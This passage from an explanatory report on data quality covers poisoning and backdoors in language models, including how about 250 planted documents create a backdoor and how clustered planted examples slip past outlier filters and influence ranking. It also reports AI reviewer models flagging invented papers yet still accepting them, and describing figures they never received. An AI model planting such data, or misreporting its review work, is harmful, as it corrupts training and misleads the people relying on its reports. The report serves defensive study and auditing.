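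But blanking values can also do harm. When the simulated data contained no errors, the model-based check still flagged 4.5% of the records, and removing them raised the average prediction error from 0.132 to 0.139. In the real database, the check flagged 20 of 232 accepted values, and about half of those 20 were legitimate. An exceptional material is hard to predict from its neighbours, so the check is most likely to flag the values that a search is meant to find. Blanking every flagged value would bias the database towards ordinary materials.

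The team's answer is to store each doubtful value outside the training set, with its source and the reason for the doubt, so that someone can restore it later. A physically impossible value can be rejected, but one that disagrees with a model can only be reviewed or given less weight. This approach seems right for measurements that people can look up again, but it works less well where a rule requiring complete records encourages staff to guess.

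Missing context was an even bigger obstacle than wrong numbers. Between 39% and 72% of the accepted values, depending on which conditions the researchers compared, had a counterpart with the same recorded details but a clearly different value. Both values may be correct but measured under different conditions that nobody recorded, such as different crystal phases. A model can't learn to tell them apart, and deleting either one wouldn't supply the missing condition.

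### Planted examples

#### How few documents can be enough

*Data poisoning* means adding or changing training examples to influence what a model learns. One kind creates a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular signal. The model otherwise works normally, so its score on an ordinary test set may not change.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, so the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest models'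 training text. These results call into question the earlier practice of describing the threat mainly by the share of data an attacker controls.

The backdoor only made the models produce meaningless text, so the study doesn't establish that 250 documents could plant a more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Its largest model was also much smaller than today's leading ones, and the pattern may not continue at their scale. An attacker would still have to get the documents into the training set, and the training that companies do before release might weaken the effect.

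Despite these limits, the result undermines audits that rely on random samples. If 250 of a collection's 250 million documents are planted, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one. To have a 50% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 693,000, and would still need to recognize the planted document.

#### Why removing outliers can fail

An obvious defence is to remove examples that look unusual. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, first released in 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang created poisoned examples that got past a range of common outlier filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The classifiers were simple and the attacks assumed detailed knowledge of the data, so these figures are not estimates for modern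 systems, but attackers can still make harmful examples look ordinary.

Outlier filters compare each example with the rest of the data, which includes the planted examples. Suppose the store has 970 genuine readings with a mean of 4 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. A filter that removes readings more than three standard deviations from the mean has an upper limit of 7 °C. Now someone adds 30 records of 6.9 °C, all labelled "safe". These records lie below the limit, and they raise it to about 7.4 °C by increasing both the mean and the standard deviation.

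Only about six of the genuine readings are above 6.5 °C, so the planted records outnumber them five to one in that range, despite being 3% of the data. Even if inspectors labelled all six "at risk", a model will probably learn that goods are safe at around 7 °C. The planted records are also close together, so a filter that removes isolated points would be more likely to remove the genuine ones.

A fixed reference helps for the same reason it helped against sensor drift. A limit calculated from older, trusted readings would have stayed at 7 °C. But the planted records would still have passed, because 6.9 °C is a possible temperature. To detect them, the auditor needs to know how that temperature affects the goods.

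#### Influence estimates

An *influence estimate* predicts how a model would change if one training example were missing. For a trained model with n training examples, removing example z changes the loss on a test example t by roughly

(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the average training loss around the trained parameters. Koh and Liang introduced this method to modern machine learning in 2017. It avoids retraining the model once for every example. Manoj and colleagues recommend using this kind of ranking to decide which records to review first.

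Ranking records by influence can fail to expose planted examples when they come in groups. Suppose a simple model predicts safety at about 7 °C from the share of nearby records labelled "safe". With 30 planted records labelled "safe" and six genuine ones labelled "unsafe", it gives an 83.3% probability of safety. Removing one planted record lowers this to 82.9%, while removing one genuine record raises it to 85.7%. Each genuine record therefore has about five times as much influence as each planted one, so an auditor who started with the most influential records would review the genuine ones first.

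The direction of the change is more informative than its size, because removing a planted record moves the prediction towards the truth. But to recognize this, the auditor needs at least one record near 7 °C with a label known to be correct. Removing suspicious records as a group also helps, because the prediction falls to zero once all 30 are gone.

#### Trusted subsets

A trusted subset consists of records that someone has verified independently. Its size matters less than whether it is clean and covers the right cases. Recent figures on this come from Wang and colleagues' survey detector, which looks for AI answers rather than planted examples. With five verified human respondents as a reference, its average AUROC was 0.751. Replacing one of the five with an AI respondent lowered it to 0.730, and replacing two lowered it to 0.692. Using 100 verified respondents instead of five raised it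 only to about 0.79. The detector also performed noticeably worse with references from a different survey.

The main difficulty in using verified records to find a backdoor is including the signal that triggers it. Even a thousand records won't reveal the planted behaviour if none contains that signal. An auditor can find the false "safe" labels at 7 °C because temperature is a known column, so they can deliberately collect verified examples at that temperature. Verified records help much less when the signal could be any phrase in any document.

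#### Robust training

Robust training is meant to limit the effect of bad examples that remain in the data. One way is to change the loss so that large errors count for less. Manoj and colleagues compared this with other approaches in their simulation, where 15% of the records were wrong. The errors are on a logarithmic scale, and lower is better.

| Training data and method | Average prediction error |
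|---|---|
| No errors in the data | 0.132 |
| Uncleaned data, ordinary loss | 0.175 |
| Uncleaned data, robust loss | 0.153 |
| Suspicious records given less weight | 0.140 |
| Errors removed or repaired | 0.136 |

The robust loss removed about half of the damage, but almost none when 30% of the records were wrong. These errors were accidental. A deliberate attack would be harder to resist because a planted record needn't have a large error. Once the model has learned that 7 °C is safe, it fits the planted records well and has large errors on the six genuine ones, so a robust loss would reduce the weight of the genuine records.

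Splitting the training data guarantees a limit on how much planted examples can affect a prediction, even if nobody recognizes them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that uses a fixed rule to assign each example to one of many groups, trains a separate model on each group and has the models vote. Each added example can affect only one model. If 40 of 50 models vote "at risk" and 10 vote "safe", an attacker must change at least 15 votes to produce a tie, so 14 added examples can't change the result, whatever they contain.

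On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that at least half of the test results would not change even if an attacker added more than 500 images. On the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, they could guarantee this against only nine. Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, which lowers accuracy on harder tasks. The method also doesn't scale to large language models, because a guarantee against 250 planted documents requires a winning margin of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 separately trained models.

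For very large collections, controlling who can add data may be more practical than finding planted examples afterwards. If the source of each document is recorded, the auditor can limit how many documents any one source contributes, or remove everything from a source that proves bad.

### What each search needs

The three searches depend on different resources, and a team that lacks one of them should expect weak results from that search.

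| Search | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invented records | Rules about what genuine data look like, from people who know the field | The forger knows the rules |
| Wrong values and labels | A reasonably good model, or several independent reports | Most of the data share the same error |
| Planted examples | A clean reference set that covers the affected cases, or reliable records of sources | Nobody knows which cases are affected |

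Rules are the easiest to start with, since a symmetry rule or a GRIM test works on a single record or table. Models need more data and produce more false alarms, but they can flag a value that breaks no known rule. A clean reference set takes the most work because people have to verify every record in it, and it can easily be too small. If someone checks 300 random records and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be close to 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 bad records in an archive of a million.

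The team should choose and verify the reference set first, because later filters may remove unusual but genuine records. It should also remove duplicates before running confident learning. If a mislabelled record has a copy in another part of the data, the model will learn the wrong label from the copy and confidently predict it for the original.

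## Checking what language models and agents do with false inputs

The checks described so far compare a record with something an engineer has to supply, such as past readings, a second thermometer or a set of verified labels. A language model already has some outside information from its training text, which covers medicine, geography and arithmetic. It can therefore flag an adult's resting heart rate of 220 beats per minute, or a taxi ride that ends before it starts, even if nobody has written a rule for either.

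That information is general. The training text probably mentions that refrigerated stores run at about 4 °C, which makes the false reading of 4.1 °C more plausible, but it contains nothing about whether this sensor has drifted. A language model can therefore catch errors that conflict with common knowledge or with other parts of its input. To detect drift in the store's sensor, it needs a reading from a second thermometer, just as any other check does.

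Developers also train language models to use the information they receive. An assistant that rejected a company's new price list because it contradicted older prices in the training text would be useless. *When Helpfulness Backfires* describes honesty and helpfulness as separate aims of this training, which mainly changes the form of a model's outputs and adds little knowledge. The aims conflict when the easiest way to help is to repeat a false statement from the request.

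Suppose an assistant has to judge whether the store's goods are below their 5 °C limit. It receives the sensor's reading of 4.1 °C and a note from a technician whose calibrated thermometer showed 7.1 °C among the goods. The assistant can go wrong in three ways.

| Failure | The assistant's answer | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to notice | "Safe", with no mention of the note | A separate program that compares the two figures |
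| Noticing without acting | Mentions the 3 °C gap, then "safe" | A rule that such a gap blocks the verdict |
| Trusting the wrong source | Explains that the technician probably misread the thermometer, then "safe" | A stated order of priority, or a third measurement |

"Noticing" here means only that the output mentions the problem or corrects for it. All three answers end in the same wrong verdict, so an engineer can't use a test that scores only the verdict to choose a remedy.

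### Errors in tables

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find errors in tables without a rule for each error. Its benchmark has 53 tasks built from 27 real tables. Experts wrote programs that plant one kind of error in at most 10% of a table's rows, always where ignoring the error would change the answer. Varying the size of the tables produced 2,980 test cases. The main comparison used 313 of them, each with a table of ten columns and about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

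The five kinds of error were blank cells, placeholders such as 9999, mixed formats, outliers and contradictory fields. An ordinary validity check would catch most errors of the first three kinds, so outliers and contradictory fields are the most relevant here. The table shows how often models that could write and run code gave exactly the right answer.

| Model, with code | Clean tables | Outliers | Contradictory fields |
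|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 83.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1% | 60.4% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 64.6% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 64.6% | 44.6% |
| o3-mini | 75.5% | 33.3% | 25.0% |

The paper's introduction reports a 59% loss for o4-mini on altered tables, which matches the result for contradictory fields alone. Averaged over all five kinds of error, the model got about 62% right, a loss of 38 percentage points.

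Contradictions are probably harder to find than outliers because a program can find many outliers without understanding the subject. A taxi fare of $10,000 stands out in a column of fares. But if a patient's record lists a weight of 70 kg, a height of 1.75 m and a body mass index of 32, each number is ordinary, and the error appears only when someone divides 70 by 1.75² and gets 22.9. An engineer who thought of that rule could use it to check a million patients. The benchmark measures whether a model comes up with the rule without being given it, although the instructions warn of all five kinds of error in general terms.

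A model's answer alone doesn't show whether it noticed the error. Gu and colleagues found that models with code often applied generic routines, such as dropping every incomplete row, without identifying what was wrong, and such a routine can still give the correct answer. A model may also notice the error but repair it wrongly. The model o4-mini succeeded 67.6% of the time when the right correction was to drop a row, but only 44.8% of the time when it had to work out the true value from other cells. In some of those failures, it may have found the bad row and dropped it. Experts designed each task to have one objectively correct repair, which makes scoring reliable but leaves out the many real cases where two repairs are defensible.

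Access to code matters most for large tables. Without it, models tended to work through the rows one by one, and their accuracy fell almost to zero on tables of 16,000 tokens. With code, table size made little difference to accuracy.

### Old, conflicting and empty results from tools

An *agent* is a language model that calls tools, such as a search engine or a database, and uses their results to choose its next step. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) introduces software that sits between an agent and its tools. The software records a normal run, then repeats it with the same tool results except for one, which it replaces with a faulty result, so any new mistake must come from that fault.

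Five agents, built on four models, each ran through 120 scenarios. The best agent, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 and the worst, which used Llama 3.3, passed 77. The agents dealt well with visible failures such as timeouts and refused permissions, passing 184 of 200 runs. The table shows the five agents' combined results for less visible faults.

| What the tool returned | What the agent had to do | Passed, of 50 |
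|---|---|---|
| A result with an invented fact added | Not repeat it | 49 |
| A value that conflicted with another tool's | Report the conflict | 26 |
| An outdated value | Say that it might be out of date | 25 |
| An answer to a different question | Detect the mismatch | 23 |
| An empty result, with no error message | Not treat it as a "no" | 21 |

The last fault could occur in the store if an agent queried the alarm log for last night's alarms and got an empty result. This could mean either that there were no alarms or that the query failed, so an agent that reported no alarms would be guessing.

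In one scenario, the five agents had to find the most recent figure for India's population. The software replaced the tool's real answer, about 1.43 billion for 2024, with the 2011 census figure of 1,210,569,573. Three agents presented the old figure as current. One of them, the Llama agent, wrote that the current population was about 1.21 billion "based on the 2011 census". This is a borderline case between failing to notice the problem and noticing it without acting, because the answer included the date that should have ruled out the figure. The DeepSeek agent pointed out that the census wasn't current and added a 2024 estimate from the United Nations.

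An outdated value is harder to reject than an invented fact because it used to be true. It comes from a real source, has the right units, and matches plenty of older text. But the tool's response included the year, so a line of code that rejects any "current" figure more than two years old would have caught the old census figure every time.

Mazumder and Lia tried several fixes on the Llama agent. Repeating failed calls raised its passes on timeouts from 3 of 10 to all 10. This didn't help with outdated values, because a tool that returns an old figure reports no failure, so the agent doesn't repeat the call. The agent passed only three or four of the ten outdated-value scenarios, whichever fix was used. Combining all the fixes raised its passes on empty results from one to seven. Smaller changes mean little, because the agent's score varied even without a fix. It passed one of the ten different-question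 scenarios in the main comparison and three in this experiment. For the remaining faults, Mazumder and Lia recommend checking dates, consistency between calls and the relevance of results.

The findings have substantial limitations. The researchers wrote the scenarios with outdated, conflicting, irrelevant and empty results themselves, so they ask readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. Each agent faced only ten scenarios of each kind, with one fault at a time. The automatic pass criteria rely on fixed patterns, and their results sometimes differed from a language model's judgments of the same runs. Even so, the gap between 184 of 200 for visible failures and 95 of 200 for defective data is too large for these problems to explain easily.

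### When a sensor and a user disagree

Some systems give a language model both sensor readings and a person's own account. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) tests models only on cases where the two conflict. For example, a smartwatch's motion readings indicate walking, while the user claims to be sitting at a desk. The model has to choose one of four answers, and the one that fits the sensor is always counted as correct. The researchers use the term *authority inversion* for following the user when the sensor should have priority.

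The paper tested four models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on 252 conflicts of three kinds. Its headline total of 576 covers only the 144 conflicts about physical activity, each given to all four models. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Sensor data | Sensor's answer | User's answer | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion readings, as raw numbers | 2 | 561 | 13 | 576 |
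| Smart-home log, with room names | 32 | 157 | 3 | 192 |
| Health readings, with labels and personal baselines | 82 | 22 | 136 | 240 |

The models followed the user less often when the sensor data was more readable. In the last row, more than half of the answers matched neither the sensor nor the user, so the results are less reassuring than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the problem disappears for health readings. The researchers acknowledge that the three kinds of test differ in subject as well as format.

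#### The proposed mechanism

A language model processes its input into a long list of numbers, its *internal state*, and calculates a score for each possible answer from it. With four possible answers, at most four independent directions in this space can affect the choice, although the state has 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions in these models. Adding sensor data or a user's claim to the prompt moves the state. The *context integration ratio* measures how much of the movement counts:

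CIR = ‖Πδ‖ / ‖δ‖

Here δ is the state's movement, excluding any change in its overall length, which doesn't affect the choice. Π keeps only the part of δ that lies along the answer directions. If δ has a length of 10 and that part has a length of 0.5, the ratio is 0.05. A movement in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have a ratio of about √(4/4,095), or 0.031.

The ratio was between 0.027 and 0.080 for the motion readings and between 0.066 and 0.165 for the users' claims. Zhang and colleagues infer that the raw numbers hardly reach the part of the state that determines the answer, so the answer depends almost entirely on the user's sentence. However, only Llama's ratio was as low as a random movement's. GLM-4 has the same number of dimensions, but its ratio was more than twice as high.

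The researchers also pushed the internal state towards the correct answer, which changed 80.2% of the wrong answers, while random pushes of the same size changed none. This confirms they found the directions that control the answer. It is weaker evidence about why the sensor data failed to move the state that way, because the researchers had to know the correct answer to choose the direction of the push.

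When two of the models received sensor data with no conflicting claim, they answered only 28.6% and 40.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. This supports the idea that the models couldn't interpret the data. Describing the activity results as "trusting the user over the sensor" is therefore misleading, because data the models could barely interpret was unlikely to outweigh the user's claim. One of the four models, Llama 3.1, had received no training to follow instructions or please users, yet it followed the user's claim at least 90% of the time, so a tendency to agree with users can't be the whole explanation.

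Zhang and colleagues' remedy weakens the effect of the user's claim in the model's last layers. It raised accuracy on the motion readings from near zero to between 21.9% and 27.5%, which is higher than either of the prompt-based methods they tried achieved but about the same as guessing. Suppressing the claim stopped the models from copying it, but they still couldn't use the motion readings. A designer could instead have a conventional activity classifier interpret the readings and give the language model its result in words, along with a plain statement that the user disagrees.

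#### Sensors can be wrong too

Zhang and colleagues report that the sensor data were correct in every test. A model may still be right to doubt a sensor, because sensors drift and people often know what they are doing, but they argue that a model with a sensible distrust of sensors would have distrusted the health readings as well.

That reply convincingly rules out the idea that the models had weighed the evidence and judged the sensor unreliable, but it doesn't follow that sensors should take priority over people. In the Lion Air crash, the angle-of-attack sensor was off by 21° and the pilots, who kept trying to raise the nose, were right. Zhang and colleagues want designers to state openly which source takes priority for each use, rather than prefer sensors in general. A health monitor might rely on its heart-rate sensor to detect an irregular heartbeat and on the patient to report how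 tiring a walk felt. For the store, if the sensor and the technician disagree, someone should check again with another calibrated thermometer rather than automatically trust either one.

### Papers with invented results

A document can mislead as a whole even if each sentence is plausible. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write scientific papers about experiments that never took place. Three other models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers and scored them from 1 to 10.

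The researchers set two acceptance thresholds using 200 real submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Under the stricter threshold, the reviewers accepted about the same share of real papers as the conference did, 31.7%. The looser threshold was the score above which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance.

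| How the invented paper misled | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | o3 raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 38.4% |
| Chose favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Added elaborate invented statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 29.4% |
| Polished the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| Hid a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 25.9% |
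| Used all five methods | 52.0% | 69.0% | 50.6% |

Papers that claimed extraordinary improvements did about twice as well as real submissions. Such claims mostly raised the score, though they should make a reviewer more suspicious.

The reviews also contain the clearest examples of a model noticing a problem but not acting on it. Of the o3 reviews that included a concern about the paper's integrity, 26% to 52% still gave an accepting score, depending on the type of deception in the paper. For o4-mini the share was 50% to 100%, but those percentages are based on few papers because its reviews included such concerns for fewer than one paper in ten.

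Jiang and colleagues then mixed 50 invented papers with 50 real ones and asked each of three models to classify them. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, where guessing would have scored 50%. The best model, o3, flagged 82% of the invented papers and 45% of the real ones, which is better than "near chance" suggests. It would still be hard to use, because if 10 of 1,000 submissions were invented, o3 would flag about 8 of them along with roughly 445 real papers.

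Some of this failure is unavoidable because the reviewers received only the paper and couldn't run its experiments. If results are invented carefully enough, the paper looks the same as a report of real work. Human reviewers face the same limit, though the study didn't test any. To catch invented results, a journal needs evidence from outside the paper, such as the raw data, the code or a record of when the experiments ran.

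### Contradictions within a document

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors that a reader could detect from the manuscript alone. For example, one abstract claimed a 2.5-fold increase in speed while the results section reported 2.25. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, detected 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request to review the altered manuscripts.

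Detection rates varied widely. Pixtral-Large caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08. Qwen caught at most 3% of the numbers that contradicted other numbers. Neither model caught any claim that reversed the direction of an effect, such as a claim that accuracy fell with depth when the tables showed it rising.

Giving the models the figures as well as the text made detection worse and raised the scores. When the models had only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had never received. The scores were also of little use for ranking papers. For 165 ICLR submissions from 2026, human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances, while the models' averages were all between 7.0 and 8.1.

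Both models are old by late 2026, but their low detection rate still shows that a fluent, favourable review from such a model is poor evidence that the model compared the abstract with the results. The rate doesn't show that human reviewers do better, because Alharbi didn't measure how many of the planted errors they would have caught.

### False medical statements

The same problem is more serious in hospital notes. According to Health Data Management's *Feeding AI bad info can cause catastrophic health guidance*, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested nine language models with more than a million prompts and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They used real discharge summaries with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by doctors. Each case was worded in several ways, from neutral to emotional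 or leading.

One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models accepted the advice without flagging it as unsafe. In Health Data Management's report, Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, says that the phrasing of a claim influences these models more than its accuracy does.

The agents in AgentCheck, by contrast, resisted invented facts in 49 of 50 runs. The two results don't necessarily conflict. A false recommendation in a discharge note is hard to spot because medical advice belongs there and the other recommendations are genuine. Health Data Management's article gives no error rates, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often. The researchers suggest that hospitals use their data to measure how often a model passes on a false statement before they deploy it.

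### How far the results apply to newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. The most recent evidence is for DeepSeek's V4 models. In AgentCheck, V4 Pro passed nine of the ten scenarios with empty results and eight of the ten with an answer to a different question, while Llama passed one of the ten in each group. V4 Pro passed only five of the ten scenarios with outdated values, no better than agents that used much weaker models.

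More capable models should be better at detecting false inputs when the input contains evidence that it is false, such as a body mass index that doesn't match the height and weight. Greater capability can't help when there is no such evidence, as with a single plausible made-up temperature.

### Telling the model to be careful

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to look for errors, but a general instruction doesn't specify which columns to compare. Every prompt in *RADAR* warned of all five kinds of error, and o4-mini still got most of the tables with contradictory fields wrong.

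Adding a one-sentence instruction to check the abstract's numbers against the tables, and statements about figures against the figures, raised the detection rate of Alharbi's reviewers from 12.1% to 22.2%. The instruction is worth adding, but the reviewers still missed 78% of the errors.

When Jiang and colleagues asked their reviewer models to check for invented content as part of the review, the models raised more concerns, but these did not lower the scores. On the mixed set of real and invented papers, the share about which at least one model raised a concern rose from 57% to 86%. Acceptances at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%.

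Software can enforce that hold. Jiang and colleagues recommend that no paper with an integrity concern be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. The same rule would work for the store, where the software could block the verdict "safe" after a reported gap of 3 °C until a person has looked into it. A higher false-positive rate means more work for reviewers. At o3's rate of 45%, nearly half of all honest papers would need an override.

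Zhang and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step about the conflicts between sensors and users. On the UCI-based set of motion readings, this raised accuracy only from 0% to 3.7% for one model and from 1.3% to 6.2% for another, since step-by-step reasoning helps little when a model cannot read the data.

### Checking with code

Code can make comparisons that a language model skips. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks an agent's steps as it analyses data. (The system is called RADAR but is unrelated to Google's benchmark of the same name.) The agent has to declare which tables and columns it uses in each step, and the software compares these choices with its records about the data.

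Suppose the agent selects the rows where the country is "United States". If the software has a complete list of the column's values and the list contains only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects the step and returns the list. If it has examined only part of the column, it allows the step because the value might occur in the rest of the column. In another case, an agent tried to put two top-five rankings side by side without specifying how to match them, which would have produced 25 rows. The software rejected the step until the agent paired the entries by rank.

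Yan and colleagues compared their system with DS-STAR, an agent that checks its own work by repeatedly asking a language model. Both used DeepSeek V4 Flash on 1,054 tasks. DS-STAR made 405 *silent errors*, meaning wrong answers delivered without warning, and their system made 289. Unanswered tasks also fell, from 84 to 24, so their system didn't reduce errors by refusing to answer. But 28% of the answers it delivered were still silent errors. Mistakes in combining or converting data fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%. Mistakes in choosing the data, or which part of it to use, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%, because code can't easily check whether the agent has understood the question.

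These checks test the analysis but not the source data, so they can't reveal that every temperature in the store's table is 3 °C too low.

### Language models as data checkers

A team can use a language model to inspect records directly or to write rules that ordinary code then applies. Direct inspection is convenient but has the weaknesses described above. When o4-mini had to read the tables without running code, it correctly answered only 32.1% of the questions with contradictory fields. Fadlallah and colleagues add that the results of direct inspection depend on how the prompt is worded and may change when the check is repeated, which is a problem for audits.

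In the prototype, the language model only proposes rules. Any that fail the feasibility check go back to the model with an explanation. Accepted rules run as fixed code, so the same data always get the same result, and an auditor can read the rule that rejected a record.

Asking a language model for rules and applying them with code makes better use of the model's background knowledge than asking it to check each row. A model that misses a wrong body mass index in one row may still give the correct formula when asked how height, weight and body mass index should be related. Once someone has turned the formula into a rule, code can apply it to every row. An expert should still read the rules, because a plausible rule can delete correct data. For example, a rule that no refrigerated store exceeds 8 °C would delete a genuine reading of 19 °C after a power cut.

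### Consulting an independent source

Rules and code still can't show that a consistent statement is false, because that requires checking it against a separately compiled source. In medicine, this source can be a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relations such as which drugs treat which diseases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that Alber and colleagues used one to screen the outputs of models trained partly on planted misinformation. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful outputs, and 81.3% of its flags were correct.

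A graph like this could cast doubt on the advice about cold milk, because the graph wouldn't list milk as a treatment for bleeding. But the hospital needs another measurement to check this morning's blood pressure, because a database of general medical facts contains nothing about this patient.

Searching for more documents is a weaker check than it seems, because many of them copy one another. Ten web pages that repeat the 2011 census figure amount to one old source. The model also has to decide which document to believe. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes a test of this decision alone, using 500 invented hospital cases. In each case, a model receives an excerpt from a real clinical guideline and an altered version, and has to judge which is more trustworthy from their content, stated origin and medical plausibility. An altered guideline can copy the wording and stated origin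 of the real one. If the issuing organisation digitally signs the guideline, software can reject the altered version before the model has to choose.

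## Testing the system with planted errors and deciding how to respond

A team that has installed signatures, sensor comparisons and code-based rules still doesn't know how many corrupted inputs get past them. The team can find out by planting known errors in sound data and counting how many the system catches. Past records can't be used for this because nobody knows which of them are false.

### Planting the errors

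The test needs held-out data, records that nobody used to build the checks or set their alarm limits. The team should first compare these records with an independent reference, because any real error left in them would count as a false alarm if a check caught it. The team then plants one kind of error at a time, in several sizes.

| Corruption | How to plant it in the store's data | Sizes to try |
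|---|---|---|
| Offset | Subtract a constant from every temperature | 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3 °C |
| Drift | Subtract an amount that grows every day | 0.005, 0.02 and 0.1 °C a day |
| Stuck value | Repeat one reading | 6 hours, 2 days, 2 weeks |
| Replayed data | Copy an earlier period and change the dates | A day, a week, a month |
| Wrong unit | Record the compressor's power in kilowatts instead of watts | An hour, a day, every record |
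| Invented record | Have a colleague, and then a program, make up readings | 1%, 10% and 50% of records |
| Skewed coverage | Delete records made at night | 10%, 50% and all of them |

Carelessly planted errors leave clues that real errors wouldn't. Subtracting 0.25 °C from a reading of 4.1 gives 3.85, and a check could catch the error from the extra decimal place alone. Rounding the altered readings removes that clue.

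The next step is to run the validity checks on the altered data. If the wrong unit were Fahrenheit, 4.1 °C would become 39.4 and fail the range check. A compressor reading of 1.2 kilowatts stored as 1.2 watts passes a limit of 0 to 3,000 watts and looks like an idle compressor. Errors that the checks reject belong in a separate count, because including them would inflate the detection rate for errors that pass.

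The team then runs the whole system twice, once on the original data and once on the altered data, as AgentCheck did with its faulty tool results. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, any difference in the final decisions comes from the planted error. The results that matter are the detection rate, the delay before the first alarm, and how much the error harms the decision.

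A small error can cause large harm. Suppose the store's hourly temperatures are normally distributed around 4 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the goods must stay below 5 °C. About 2.3% of hours are then too warm. A check flags any reading more than 1.5 °C from 4 °C, and the team plants offsets that make the sensor read too low.

| Planted offset | Readings flagged | Warm hours that the record hides |
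|---|---|---|
| 0.25 °C | 0.6% | 73% |
| 0.5 °C | 2.3% | 94% |
| 1 °C | 16% | 99.9% |
| 3 °C | 99.9% | Practically all |

The check hardly ever flags an offset of 0.25 °C, but even that offset makes the system miss most of the hours it is meant to find. A team that planted only the 3 °C offset would not see this problem and would conclude that the check works. The team should therefore work out which errors change decisions before it sets a detection target.

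Detection delay matters for the same reason. The cumulative-sum test described earlier takes 28 days to catch a drift of 0.02 °C a day, by which time the error is 0.56 °C. If the drift is downwards, the sensor then fails to record about 96% of warm hours as warm. Skewed coverage needs a different measure, because there is no false record to flag. Testers can instead measure whether any check reports the missing nights and how much the estimated share of warm hours changes without them.

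The number of planted faults limits how precisely the test can measure a check's detection rate. If a check catches 18 of 20 faults, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If it catches 180 of 200, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%. The faults must be separate, so 500 hourly readings from one planted drift count as one fault.

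### Why good results may not carry over

The list contains only errors someone thought of, and perhaps nobody at the store imagines a delivery driver leaving a frozen pallet against the sensor. A partial remedy is to leave out each of the seven kinds of error in turn, set the alarm limits using the other six, and measure detection on the omitted kind. A sharp drop in detection on the omitted kind suggests that the checks have been fitted too closely to the listed errors. Past incidents from maintenance records are also useful because they include causes the designers didn't expect.

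People who falsify data can adapt to the checks. An employee who knows about the 1.5 °C limit could replace every reading of 5 °C or more with 4.9 °C. This changes only about 2.3% of the records, never triggers the check and hides every warm hour. A rule that counts repeated values of 4.9 °C would catch these replacements, but the employee could vary the figure. The drone detector that scored 100% on known attacks had the same weakness, and so did the tests for invented clinical trials once the forger had a list of them.

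It makes sense to ask someone who knows the checks to try to get past them. The results should state what access the tester had and how long the attempt took. The owner learns more from knowing that a tester needed a week and a key to the data store than from a detection rate averaged over easy and hard errors. If the tester fails, the result shows only that someone with that skill, access and time did not get past the checks.

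### How many alarms are real

Suppose a system receives one million records, of which 1,000 are corrupted, and a check has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 corrupted records and 9,990 sound ones, so only 8% of its alarms are justified. With π as the share of corrupted records, d as the detection rate and f as the false-positive rate,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

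In a test with 1,000 corrupted and 1,000 sound records, the same check would flag 900 of the corrupted records and 10 of the sound ones, a precision of 99%. Planted-error tests often contain a much larger share of errors than real data, so a team can't assume the same precision on its own data. It can use the test's detection and false-positive rates if the test records resemble the real ones, but it then has to estimate π for its own data to calculate precision.

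A second check with the same rates helps a great deal if its results are independent of the first's among sound records and, separately, among corrupted ones. For a sound record, for example, knowing the first check's result must not help predict the second's.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Corrupted records flagged | Sound records flagged | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 900 | 9,990 | 90% | 8% |
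| Both checks flag the record | 810 | About 100 | 81% | 89% |
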